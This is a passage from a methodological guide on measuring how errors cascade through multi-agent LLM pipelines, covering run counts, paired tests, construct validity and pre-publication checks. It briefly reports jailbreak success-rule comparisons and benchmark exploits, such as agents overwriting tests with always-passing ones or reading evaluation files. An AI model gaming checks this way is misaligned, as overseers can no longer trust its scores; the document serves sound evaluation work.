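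Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the success rule alone can matter. They translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any response without refusal phrases counted as a success, and in 2.7% when a model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. It ranked first of eight attacks under the first rule and last under the second. On one model, 31 of 50 selected responses merely translated the request back into English.

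The number of attempts changed a ranking too. On the Vicuna model, an attack that rewrites the request led one that wraps it in a science-fiction story by 32 points. After Nguyen and colleagues limited each attack to five responses, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They had also reduced its separate searches from five to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes how the same attack's success rate can fall sharply if it has to succeed on all of ten repetitions instead of one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting success over a range of attack settings, because settings such as the template and search budget affect the result.

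Pipeline studies also define attack success differently. In *From Spark to Fire*, an attack succeeds when the final output contains the planted claim. In SafeFlow, it succeeds when the system carries out the targeted unsafe behaviour, and in *Data Agents Under Attack*, a false-figure attack succeeds when the answer is close enough to the target. A 10% success rate therefore means something different in each study. Judge error may also differ. Results from two studies are comparable only if the attacks, number of attempts, success rule and treatment of halts match, or if the raw outputs are available to rescore under one rule. Rerunning both pipelines is often quicker.

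### A minimum set of scores

For most suites, safe completion is the best headline score because a pipeline can't improve it by halting. But a wrong report and a missing one lower it equally, so it should appear alongside other scores. The scores below fit on one page, and each should be reported for the pipeline with and without the defence.

| Score | Reason to report it |
| --- | --- |
| Counts of correct, wrong, halted and otherwise unusable runs, with the numbers of scheduled and applied faults | Readers can apply their own costs and compute other rates |
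| Safe completion rate on faulted runs | It gives no credit for stopping the work |
| Wrong-output rate for each fault type and framing, including the worst | An average depends on the mix of attacks |
| Correct completion rate on clean runs | Most real runs may contain no fault, so small harm there can outweigh the benefit |
| Clean-conditional loss, with a second clean run for comparison | It separates the fault's effect from tasks the pipeline could not do and from chance |
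| Share of faulted runs in which any later stage adopted the error, and the share corrected before the end | It reveals errors that a second path or a late correction kept out of the final output |
| Share of tasks with safe completion on all $k$ repetitions, with $k$ stated | It distinguishes a dependable pipeline from one that succeeds now and then on every task |

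## Deciding how many runs are enough

Suppose the filings pipeline delivers a wrong report in 45% of faulted runs without a defence and in 33% with it. How much a tester can trust that difference depends on the number of tasks and the number of runs per task, but extra runs can't make up for too few tasks.

### What repetition averages out

Two runs of a test suite can give different scores for at least four reasons.

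| What varies | Does repeating the same tasks average it out? | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The choice of tasks | No | More tasks |
| The model's random choice of words | Yes | More repetitions or more tasks |
| The model version behind a hosted service | Only if the changes affect both conditions equally | Alternating the conditions |
| The judge | Only its random mistakes, not its consistent ones | Human labels |

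Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the first two. With $n$ tasks and $T$ repetitions of each, the variance of an average score is

$\dfrac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \dfrac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$,

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between repetitions of one task. More repetitions shrink only the second term.

The first term can be large. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a test of general assistants. The model answered correctly in 44.2% of runs. If all 1,664 runs were independent, the 95% interval would extend about 2.4 points either side of that figure. The interval they report runs from 28% to 60%, because 26 questions are a small sample however often the model answers them.

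Results still vary between runs at temperature zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* ran each of 12 configurations, six of them at temperature zero, through 500 programming tasks ten times. Within a configuration, the best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At the median level of variation, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes 9 passes each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36, or 18,000 task attempts per agent. These pass counts apply only to differences on the same 500 tasks.

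On a single task, random variation between runs can hide the differences between agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of coding agent and model 52 times each on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking the agents reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, and the ranking would have applied only to that task.

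A hosted model can change at any time, even if the tester requests the same model name every time. If all the undefended runs happen on Monday and all the defended ones on Thursday, a change on Wednesday looks like an effect of the defence. Alternating undefended and defended runs avoids this.

### Several faults in one task

Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in 140 tasks, two or three in each. Figures in the same task share a filing, a question and a run. If the writer leaves out the paragraph on costs, two planted figures may disappear together, so the tester learns less from the second than from a figure in a new task.

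If $N$ faults fall into groups of average size $m$, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the faults are worth about

$N_{\text{eff}} = \dfrac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$

independent ones. Here $m$ is 2.47. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the effective number is $346 / 1.74 \approx 199$. (Allowing for the mix of twos and threes lowers it to 194.) It would be 346 with no correlation and about 140 if all the figures in a task always shared the same fate.

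Singh and Pawar report a first-stage detection rate of 72.0% for the GPT-4o judge, with an interval of 67.1% to 76.6%. Treating all 346 figures as independent gives an interval of this width. With 199 independent figures, the interval would be about 66% to 78%.

The true correlation may be lower than 0.5. In the pipeline without checks, 60.7% of the planted figures reached the final report. If they had survived independently, about 11% of reports would have contained none of them, but 18.6% contained none. That excess suggests a correlation of nearly 0.3, which would make the 346 figures equivalent to about 240 independent ones. Mustahsan and colleagues found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77, but they measured repeated runs of the same question, so their results are only a rough guide to the correlation between different faults in one task. A tester with the raw results should estimate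 the correlation directly.

### Resampling whole tasks

The bootstrap can account for this without an estimate of $\rho$, provided it resamples tasks. For the filings suite, the tester draws 140 tasks at random from the 140, with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The tester includes all the faults, repetitions and conditions for each drawn task, computes the score, and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The tester then takes the range of the middle 95% of the scores. *When Messages Go Wrong* uses this method for its main results.

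The right unit is sometimes larger than a task. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether agents break European law, has 600 requests derived from 60 originals and clusters its standard errors by original. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) clusters at the level where it applies a change, which is the tool in one benchmark and the test case in another. If several questions in the filings suite concern the same filing, the tester should resample whole filings.

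A simpler method is to average each task's runs and treat those averages as the sample. *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark, does this with three runs of each of its 146 tasks. The method works well when every task has the same number of runs. Repeatedly splitting one fixed pool of tasks can't replace it, because the spread then measures how much the results depend on the split, not how much they would vary with new tasks, as *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) explains. All of these methods become unreliable with very few tasks, and with ten or so the intervals tend to be too narrow.

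### Pairing defended and undefended runs

Some filings are hard with or without a defence. If both conditions use the same tasks, much of this difference in difficulty cancels out. Suppose the 45% and 33% from the start of the section come from 100 tasks, with one fault and one run per condition:

| | Correct with the defence | Wrong with the defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct without the defence | 47 | 8 |
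| Wrong without the defence | 20 | 25 |

McNemar's test uses only the 28 tasks whose result changed. If the defence did nothing, about half of them should have changed in each direction. The test statistic is

$\chi^2 = \dfrac{(|20 - 8| - 1)^2}{20 + 8} \approx 4.3$,

which gives a p-value of about 0.04. Had the same two rates come from separate sets of 100 tasks, the p-value would be about 0.11. With only a handful of changed results, an exact binomial test on the two counts is safer.

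Pairing also reduces the number of tasks a tester has to plan for. Let $d$ be the share of tasks whose result changes and $\delta$ the difference between the two rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the number of tasks is

$n = \dfrac{(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - \delta^2})^2}{\delta^2}$.

With $d = 0.28$ and $\delta = 0.12$, that comes to 151 tasks, each run in both conditions. An unpaired comparison would need 259 tasks in each condition. If fewer results changed by chance, so that 14% of tasks improved and 2% got worse, 85 tasks would be enough. Starting both runs from the same saved researcher output helps because it removes one source of these chance changes.

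Singh and Pawar had more than enough data to compare a final check with checks at every handoff. Of the 346 planted figures, 159 survived only with the final check and 13 only with the handoff checks. (Their appendix swaps the two labels, as the survival rates show.) The test statistic is 122, and 3.84 is enough for significance at the 5% level. This calculation assumes the figures are independent, but the statistic would still be about 48 if all the figures in a task always had the same outcome.

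For tasks with several faults or repetitions, the tester can calculate one difference per task and use a sign-flip test. The test randomly reverses the sign of each task's difference, repeats this many times, and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed one. *When Messages Go Wrong* and *OrchestraBench* both use such tests. *OrchestraBench* uses them instead of bootstrap p-values, which drop to zero whenever every task changes in the same direction.

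### More tasks or more repetitions

Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that splitting 400 runs into 100 tasks with four repetitions each gives a 68% lower standard error than ten tasks with 40 repetitions each. They assume that the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, a higher ratio than they measured. With the smallest between-task share of variance they measured, the reduction is still 61%. For any fixed number of runs, the variance formula gives a lower standard error with more tasks.

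But tasks aren't free, because someone has to write them and check the answers. If a task costs $c_t$ to prepare and a run costs $c_r$, the best number of repetitions is

$T = \sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} \times \dfrac{c_t}{c_r}}$.

If the variances are equal, a task costs \$20 and a run costs \$1, this gives four or five repetitions per task. If the tasks already exist, it is best to run each one once before repeating any. But a tester who wants to measure how consistent the pipeline is needs repetitions anyway.

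In a paired comparison, $T$ is the number of pairs of runs, and the variances are those of the difference between conditions. Repeating runs then helps more, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between tasks. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, which has 164 problems. With one unpaired run each, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable. Pairing alone or averaging over many runs alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

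In one study, Yu and colleagues tested how many measurements each agent needs. They repeatedly drew samples of 5 to 150 records for each of six agents and calculated the average ratio of change in output to change in input. At 100 records, the range of these averages was 19% to 24% as wide as at five, and they chose 100 as a practical default. The range was still narrowing, however, and fell to 16% to 19% at 150 records. These widths are consistent with ordinary sampling theory, which predicts $\sqrt{5/100}$, or 22%, at 100 records and 18% at 150.

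Using 100 runs is a compromise between precision and cost. For a failure rate near 50%, 100 independent runs give an interval of about 10 points either side, which is narrow enough to spot a weak agent but too wide to detect a 3-point difference. Yu and colleagues drew individual records, although each question had supplied three. If a tester collected 99 measurements from 33 questions, and measurements from the same question had a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth only about 50 independent measurements.

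### When nothing fails

After 30 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, the one-sided upper limit at 95% confidence. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 30 independent successes is $(1-p)^{30}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 9.5%. The usual two-sided 95% intervals run from zero to 11.6% by the exact method and to 11.4% by Wilson's, an approximation that behaves well near zero. The one-sided limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

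When all 30 runs succeed, the bootstrap gives an interval from zero to zero for the failure rate, because it only resamples observed results and none of them is a failure. The interval is therefore narrowest when the tester has observed none of the failures they are worried about.

OrchestraBench has the same problem in reverse. For three of its five fault types, none of 30 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right answer, and the paper reports zero-width intervals on the grounds that a corrupted state always spoils the result. But Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 10% of runs with one of those three fault types, so failure was not inevitable. The 30 runs also pool three routing policies. If each policy ran the same ten chains, a cautious tester would count only ten observations, and the upper limit on the success rate would be 26%. For a routing test with ten cases, the paper uses Wilson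 intervals and correctly gives zero out of ten an upper limit of 28%.

A paired comparison can also produce a zero count. *When Messages Go Wrong* reports that, when an evidence message was lost, switching from the Sequential to the Flat pipeline turned 584 failures into successes and no successes into failures. If the roughly 880 pairs were independent, the upper limit on the share of runs harmed by the switch would be 0.3%. But the pairs come from at most 100 tasks, and counting tasks instead of pairs raises the limit to 3%.

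### Many cells at once

Combining every place of entry, topology and framing in the coverage table gives 36 cells. A tester might compare the defended and undefended pipelines in each cell at the 5% significance level. If the defence has no effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{36}$, or 84%.

Holm's method keeps this chance at 5%. The tester sorts the 36 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. *When Messages Go Wrong* applies the method separately within each data set and type of measure. At the strictest threshold, 0.05/36, detecting the 12-point difference from the earlier example would take about 314 tasks per cell instead of 151.

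For two of its three benchmarks, *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* reports each contrast with the baseline, along with a confidence interval, but does not correct for multiple comparisons. That is reasonable if readers can see every contrast, but they then have to allow for the number of comparisons themselves. For most suites, it is better to name two or three main comparisons in advance, correct for those, and use the other cells only to look for weak spots.

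The cells that fail most often need fresh runs, because chance alone can make a cell look weak. Suppose all 36 cells have a true failure rate of 10% and the tester makes 60 independent runs in each. The worst cell will typically show a failure rate of about 18%. Publishing that figure as the pipeline's worst case would exaggerate the problem, and a fix that did nothing would appear to work when the cell was rerun.

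### Rules to fix before the first run

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of tasks and repetitions. A tester who instead checks the results five times, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. If an early look is necessary, perhaps because the runs are expensive, the tester can plan one with a much stricter threshold, such as 0.001. Stopping early because the interceptor is broken is fine, as long as the tester discards the affected runs in both conditions and starts again.

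Excluding failed runs can distort results as much as stopping early. In Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks, 229 of 3,240 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no usable plan, and the rate varied by condition, with 4.1% in one and 5.9% in another. The paper reports results with the failed runs excluded, with all of them counted as successful attacks, and with none of them counted as successful attacks. Switching between the last two rules changes the difference between those two conditions by 1.8 points. If a conclusion holds under all three rules, the choice of rule doesn't matter. Mustahsan and colleagues count every timeout and unrecoverable error as a wrong answer, which suits a claim about how the system performs in use.

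An exclusion rule also has to apply to every run, including those with welcome results. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked every program their agents delivered for two kinds of forbidden data use. Ten of 312 runs broke the rules, including the seven with the highest scores, which they would have kept if they had inspected only runs that looked suspiciously bad. Removing the ten runs lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the differences between the pairings' averages.

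The plan should also list the comparisons it covers. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka say they planned their test of a larger model, but they describe as exploratory their finding that one agent gained more from it than the others did. When they scored the same programs on flights from a later year, the larger model still did better, but that agent's extra gain was no longer distinguishable from noise.

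## Checking that the suite measures cascading

A narrow interval means that running the suite again would probably give a similar score. That score could still depend mostly on something other than cascading, such as the length of the chain or a defence's access to the answer key. The suite would then have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the property the test is supposed to measure.

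Many benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the property they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately. The articles also date from 2024 or earlier, before most of the work on cascading failures.

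One of the review's eight recommendations is to measure only the property being tested. In a test of cascading, the spread of an error must therefore depend on how the stages handle it. If the error would spread whatever the stages do, the result reflects the test's design rather than the pipeline's behavior.

### Five faults in an arithmetic chain

*OrchestraBench* is a useful case because it discloses many of its own weaknesses. A single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, works through a chain of calculations in which each stage uses the previous result. The tester introduces a fault through the prompt and compares the model's results with the exact answers. The five fault types all come from MAST. Two are a failing tool and an ambiguous instruction. The other three, polluted context, conflicting outputs and premature action, corrupt the state the model works from.

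Each fault type had 30 runs on the arithmetic chain and another 30 on a version that presents the same calculation as a loan application:

| Fault | Success, arithmetic | Cascade radius, arithmetic | Success, loan | Cascade radius, loan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failing tool | 100% | 0 | 70% | 0.6 |
| Ambiguous instruction | 30% | 1.4 | 40% | 1.2 |
| Polluted context | 0% | 2 | 0% | 2 |
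| Conflicting outputs | 0% | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| Premature action | 0% | 2 | 0% | 2 |

On the arithmetic chain, the model always recovered from a failing tool by doing the sum without the tool. It recovered from an ambiguous instruction when it inferred the intended operation.

Another experiment, with 750 runs, varied the chain length from three to seven stages. With tool faults excluded, the mean cascade radius rose from 0.93 to 4.67. This looks like strong evidence that longer pipelines have worse cascades.

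### Why the radius grows with depth

The fault enters at the second stage, so a chain of depth $d$ has $d - 2$ later stages for it to corrupt. For the three kinds of corrupted state, the radius was exactly $d - 2$ at every depth. This is expected when every stage has to use the number it receives, and a pocket calculator doing the same arithmetic would produce the same cascade.

Dividing the radius by the number of later stages removes the growth:

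| Depth | Later stages | Mean radius | Share of later stages corrupted | Mean radius, ambiguous instruction only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 0.93 | 93% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.85 | 93% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.80 | 93% | 2.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.63 | 91% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 4.67 | 93% | 3.7 |

The paper cites the ambiguous instructions as evidence that the test measures the model's behaviour, because their radius stays below the maximum at every depth. The model's behaviour does affect the radius at the stage where the fault enters. But if the model infers the right operation 30% of the time and otherwise corrupts every later stage, the expected radius is $0.7(d - 2)$, which is 0.7, 1.4, 2.1, 2.8 and 3.5. The observed values are close to these, so they are not evidence that any later stage corrected an error.

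The radius also provides no information beyond the success rate. In every row of the first table, on both versions of the task, it equals twice the failure rate, because each run either recovered where the fault entered or went wrong at both later stages. A tester would learn something new from the radius only in a pipeline where an error can spread part of the way and then stop.

Two other results in the paper have the same weakness. In one, retrying a stage didn't help with the corrupted states, but the fault was still present during the retry. The result applies to persistent faults, so a retry might well fix a temporary one.

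A separate experiment compares solving a problem in three steps with solving it in one. The score is the fraction of the three results, intermediate and final, that appear in the output. Both versions always get the final answer right, but the one-step version scores 0.37 and the three-step version 1.00. A one-step solution normally shows only one of the three results, so a score near 0.33 follows from the scoring rule.

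### The loan-approval rerun and the other models

*OrchestraBench* addresses concerns about construct validity mainly with the loan-approval version, in which an intake officer, a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager perform the same computation in business language. The order of the fault types stayed the same, though some rates changed.

The rerun shows that framing affects recovery from a failing tool. A drop from 30 successes in 30 runs to 21 in 30 is unlikely to be chance, even allowing for some overlap between the tasks. The difference between 12 and 9 successes is too small to support the paper's other suggestion, that the business roles helped the model interpret ambiguous instructions.

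The rerun keeps the same design, so it can't rule out that the design alone causes the cascades. The compliance officer has to use the risk analyst's number, just as the fourth arithmetic stage has to use the third stage's result. A better rerun would also give the compliance officer the original application, so that the radius would depend on whether the officer noticed the error.

The check with three models has the same limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 all recovered from every tool fault on the arithmetic chain and never from polluted context or premature action. If the design forces an error to spread, it will spread with every model, so agreement between models doesn't rule out an artefact. The models differed only in how often they recovered from ambiguous instructions (10% to 33%) and in Opus's few successes with conflicting outputs. Thirty runs per model are too few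 to rank them.

The results still seem to support a narrower finding, that on this task these Claude models can work around a broken calculator but rarely question a corrupted state. The paper calls its experiments mechanism probes and notes that one model working in stages isn't a real multi-agent system.

### What a defence can read during the test

*OrchestraBench* also tested a possible defence, a router model that could correct the state at the stage where the fault entered. Excluding tool failures, the chain recovered from 8% of faults without the router and 83% with it. In a separate test at depth 7, the router reduced the mean radius from 4.6 to 0.83.

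However, the router had received the correct value from the previous stage. In a larger rerun on 24 matched pairs, there were 16 recoveries (67%) with that value and 2 (8%) without it. The router had the same self-correction role in both versions, so nearly all of the benefit came from the value. The paper therefore does not present the router as a deployable defence.

A router in use might sometimes have access to the correct value, because when a message is corrupted in transit, the sender still has the original and can resend it. Resending doesn't help if the sender made the mistake, since there is no correct original. A tester therefore has to consider each defence together with each kind of fault.

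The general test is to list everything the defence can read while the suite is running, and ask whether it could read the same thing when that error occurs in use. For the filings pipeline, the list might be:

| Information within the defence's reach | Available in use? |
| --- | --- |
| The filing | Yes, if the pipeline passes it on |
| The correct figure from the answer key | No |
| The researcher's text from before the alteration | Only for errors that arise after the researcher has finished |
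| The researcher's memory of the correct figure | Not if the researcher misread the filing |
| The place, time or type of the planted fault | No |
| A tag or odd number format left by the interceptor | No |
| The clean run of the same task | No |

The researcher's memory is easy to overlook, because a defence can reach it just by asking the researcher to confirm the figure.

The tester should then remove each item that the defence wouldn't have in real use, one at a time, and rerun the same faults. The main result should come from the version with all of these items removed. Results with the extra information are still worth reporting as an upper limit.

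The handoff checks in Singh and Pawar's filings experiment compared figures with reference values, which a company wouldn't have for a new filing. The fall in surviving errors to 16.2% therefore shows roughly what a very well-informed check could do at the handoffs. Access to the reference values also helps explain why only 1 of the 266 interventions wrongly rejected a correct figure.

A realistic check could extract each figure from the filing a second time. Suppose the second extraction is wrong for 5% of figures and the researcher is wrong for 2%. Among 10,000 figures, the check would catch at most 200 real errors and raise about 490 false alarms. The check might still be worth having, but the published experiment can't show whether it is.

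### Pipelines that can reach the answers

The pipeline under test can also have access to information it shouldn't. Zhu and colleagues reviewed ten agent benchmarks and found that one, SWE-Lancer, kept the tests for its programming tasks in a password-protected archive that agents could still overwrite. An agent could replace the tests with a test that always passes and score 100% without solving any tasks.

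Zhu and colleagues distinguish between task validity, which means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability in question, and outcome validity, which means that a passing grade reflects real success. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had task validity problems, seven had outcome validity problems, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Some scores were too high and others too low. KernelBench overstated how often agents wrote correct code by about 31 percentage points because its tests varied too little. In one part of OSWorld, changes to websites had broken the scoring, which made a leading agent's score 28 points too low.

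More recent audits have found similar problems. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and ten working exploits. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks for shortcuts such as finding published solutions or reading evaluation files. They found evidence of these shortcuts in 67.0% of the traces from one benchmark, Frontier Science. They measure a shortcut's effect by subtracting the score an agent would get in the intended way from the score it gets with the shortcut.

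The most sensitive file in a cascade suite is probably the injection log, which lists every altered figure next to the original. A stage with access to the file system could read the log and appear better at catching errors than it is. The log and the answer key should be on a machine that the pipeline can't reach.

### Eight tests to run before publication

The checklist from Zhu and colleagues is a good starting point, but its subject is whether agents solve tasks. A suite that plants errors needs further tests of its own:

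| Test | Example for the filings pipeline | Result that should stop publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Null fault | Change $63.1 billion to $63,100 million | The harmless change could account for the effect claimed for real faults |
| Fault that must cause failure | Replace the researcher's figures with another company's | More than a stray run passes |
| Useless defence | Stamp every message "checked" without reading it | The headline score improves |
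| Perfect repair | Restore the correct figure where the defence acts | Success stays well below the clean rate, with no known reason |
| Trivial baseline | Fill in a report template with a script | The script reproduces the result claimed for language models |
| No dependency | Alter a figure that the answer doesn't need | More runs fail than in the clean condition |
| Second detector | Have people label a sample of outputs | The main comparison changes direction or disappears |
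| Held-out faults | Use error types and sizes that the defence's builders never saw | The claimed general benefit disappears |

**Null faults.** *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tests model judges on medical tasks. It plants clinical errors and also makes 60 harmless changes, such as reordering the fields in a request or adding a trailing zero to a number. A judge that objects to a harmless change is reacting to the edit rather than to a medical mistake.

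A tester also needs enough runs to rely on a null result. Suppose a tester compares 150 null-fault runs with their clean runs. In 9 pairs only the null-fault run is wrong, and in 8 only the clean run is wrong. The estimated effect is 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to +6. That is precise enough for a suite that claims a 12-point effect, but not for one that claims a 5-point effect.

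Runs in which a scheduled fault never occurred can't replace null faults. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, 55 of the 450 runs with a scheduled fault didn't receive it. The agent made no tool call in 29 of those 55, and the 55 also had lower scores under fault-free conditions, so they were a different and weaker group of runs.

**Faults that must cause failure.** If another company's figures go through the whole pipeline and the report still passes, either the scoring is broken or the pipeline has a second source for the right figures. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to their own checks in *CatchBench*, which tests methods for auditing agents, partly on faults they planted. For one planted fault type, their checks found no shortcut that would give the fault away, but they left the question open because they hadn't shown that the checks could find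 a shortcut if there was one.

A useless defence can score well on survival rate, the share of planted figures that reach the final report. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, deleting three quarters of all figures at random, right or wrong, would cut the survival rate from 60.7% to about 15%, slightly lower than the real checks achieved. Their checks clearly didn't work this way, since they almost never rejected a correct figure. But survival rate alone can't distinguish the two, so it shouldn't be the headline score.

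**Perfect repair.** Yu and colleagues switched off selected agents' functions, which lowered accuracy to about 17%. Each repair method could then restore one agent's original instructions. Restoring the agent that their model selected raised accuracy to about 31%. The undamaged workflows reached only 32%, so the repair recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, which the 31% alone would not show. If a perfect repair doesn't bring success back to the clean rate, the injection may have damaged something else. The repair may also have come after another stage had used the wrong figure, so it should act at the same point as the defence.

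It also matters whether the pipeline could have recovered without a defence. He et al. added a fault to their benchmark only after recording a permitted sequence of actions that would let the agent see contradicting evidence before it used the false information. Without such a sequence, an agent's failure to reject the error is weak evidence about its judgement.

**Trivial baselines.** Zhao and colleagues found that simple rules could solve parts of their own data. One task is to spot permissions that an agent doesn't need. In one of the six sources, a rule that accepts the first permission and flags the rest found all 510 unnecessary ones with no false alarms, because the data always listed the needed permission first. In another data set, where they had planted faults in records of real runs, a rule based only on how they had planted the faults found every one.

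The length of a run can also reveal whether it failed. In one collection of programming runs, failed runs were shorter. Information about how the steps depended on one another seemed to improve failure detection considerably with a linear correction for length, but the improvement almost disappeared with a more flexible correction. In a cascade suite, faults that stop a run early could similarly let a detector rely on length.

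A baseline should be as simple as possible without being so weak that beating it shows little. *OrchestraBench* includes ten routing cases with missing or misleading keywords. Claude got all ten right, as did a simple program that compared the words of each task description with examples, while a keyword router got none. Comparing Claude only with the keyword router would make the model's reasoning seem more valuable on these cases than it was.

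**Removing the dependency.** The tester can reuse the tasks rejected earlier because the planted figure didn't change the answer. If these tasks produce more wrong answers with the planted figure than in clean runs, the alteration is disrupting the pipeline in some other way. The scorer should check only the answer in this test, since the report may still contain the wrong figure.

He and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the evidence that allows an agent to recover. In the airline tasks, removing a cue to reread the reservation raised adoption of the false report from 76 to all 115 runs. When they instead made the stored reservation agree with the false report, adoption rose from 47 to all 56 runs. These increases suggest that the agents that avoided the error had used the evidence rather than been lucky.

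*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two criteria from the social sciences. Convergent validity means that measures of the same property should agree, and discriminant validity means that they should be distinguishable from measures of other properties. A detector of adoption therefore has to agree with human labels on adoption, and it must not react merely because a fault is present.

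Clean runs can't test the second requirement. In the study by He and colleagues, a program that checked for violations of rules learned from the database raised no false alarms in 40 clean runs, but it flagged 29 of 32 faulted runs in which the agent had not adopted the error. A model judge given the definition of the fault flagged 5 of the 32 clean runs it could assess and 16 of 20 faulted runs without adoption. Both methods mostly detected that something was wrong with the run, rather than adoption of the error. The sample for the second detector should therefore include many runs in which a stage received the error and rejected it.

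Held-out faults should include new kinds of error, not just new numbers of the same kind. The handoff checks in Singh and Pawar's experiment accepted any figure within 2% of the reference, so an error of 1% would pass every check. Singh and Pawar acknowledge that they didn't test shifts below 5%. A held-out set for these checks should include small shifts, figures from the wrong year, and correct figures with the wrong explanation. If the checks catch only large numeric errors, their builders can still publish that narrower claim.

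Researchers can also respond to other failed tests by narrowing their claim instead of discarding the data set. Zhao and colleagues kept their planted faults to study how detectors behave, but did not treat the results as evidence about real failures. Finding such limits early needn't be expensive. All the model calls for *OrchestraBench*, including the ablation that changed the meaning of the router result, cost about $4.

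## Deciding how far the results generalise

A suite that passes these tests supports claims only about the tasks, models, topologies and faults it includes. Readers usually want to know whether the results also hold for others, such as next year's filings, a newer model, a pipeline with an extra reviewer, or errors that occur without being injected. Each of these generalisations needs its own evidence, because a result that holds for new tasks may not hold for new models.

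### New tasks

The most harmful fault in one kind of task can be nearly harmless in another. These are failure rates for the Flat pipeline in *When Messages Go Wrong*, which sends the deciding agent a second copy of the evidence:

| Task domain | Corrupted content | Partial content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Reddit-like forum | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| Office work | 33.3% | 100% |
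| Software bugs | 3.1% | 100% |

Both faults did less harm in the fifth domain, site administration. Across the four domains in the table, partial content looks far worse than corrupted content, with an average failure rate of 88% against 51%. A team that relied on this average when building a shopping assistant would work on partial content first, even though corrupted content makes almost all of its runs fail.

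Part of the reversal comes from the scoring, because the forum, office and software tasks fail if required evidence is missing. In a shopping task, the action on the website may already have succeeded when a later fault changes the evidence for it. A suite that scored only the answers might rank the faults differently. The comparison also covers only Flat. The other two pipelines failed over 96% of the tasks they could otherwise do, which left little difference between faults to rank.

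To extend a result to new tasks, a tester needs separate results from several domains that resemble the intended work. A useful check is to recalculate the overall result with each domain left out in turn. When the researchers did this, Flat's advantage over the Sequential pipeline stayed between 17.6 and 29.5 percentage points. Five domains are still few, because if each were equally likely to favour either pipeline, all five would agree by chance one time in 16. For the filings pipeline, the domains might be industries. Banks don't normally report a cost of goods sold, so a suite built on manufacturers is weak evidence about reports on banks.

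The order of results seems to generalise across domains better than their size. Yu and colleagues tested REPA, their model for predicting how much an error changes the final output, in ten domains. The rank correlation between predicted and observed propagation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81, and was at least 0.82 in eight domains. The mean absolute error, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. For questions about DNA, the correlation was 0.93 and the error was 0.02. For photosynthesis, the correlation was still 0.82 but the error was 0.39, so the predicted order was useful in both domains, but the predicted amounts were useful only for DNA.

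Domains with large errors are hard to identify in advance. Errors tended to be smaller in domains where the model answered more questions correctly, but with ten domains, a correlation as strong as the reported −0.55 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The model was equally accurate on DNA and the Roman Empire, yet REPA's error was 0.02 on DNA and 0.32 on the Roman Empire. Yu and colleagues don't report using REPA fitted in one domain to predict another. Each domain had its own 100 questions for fitting, so the results support refitting REPA for a new domain, but not reusing an old fit.

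### New topologies

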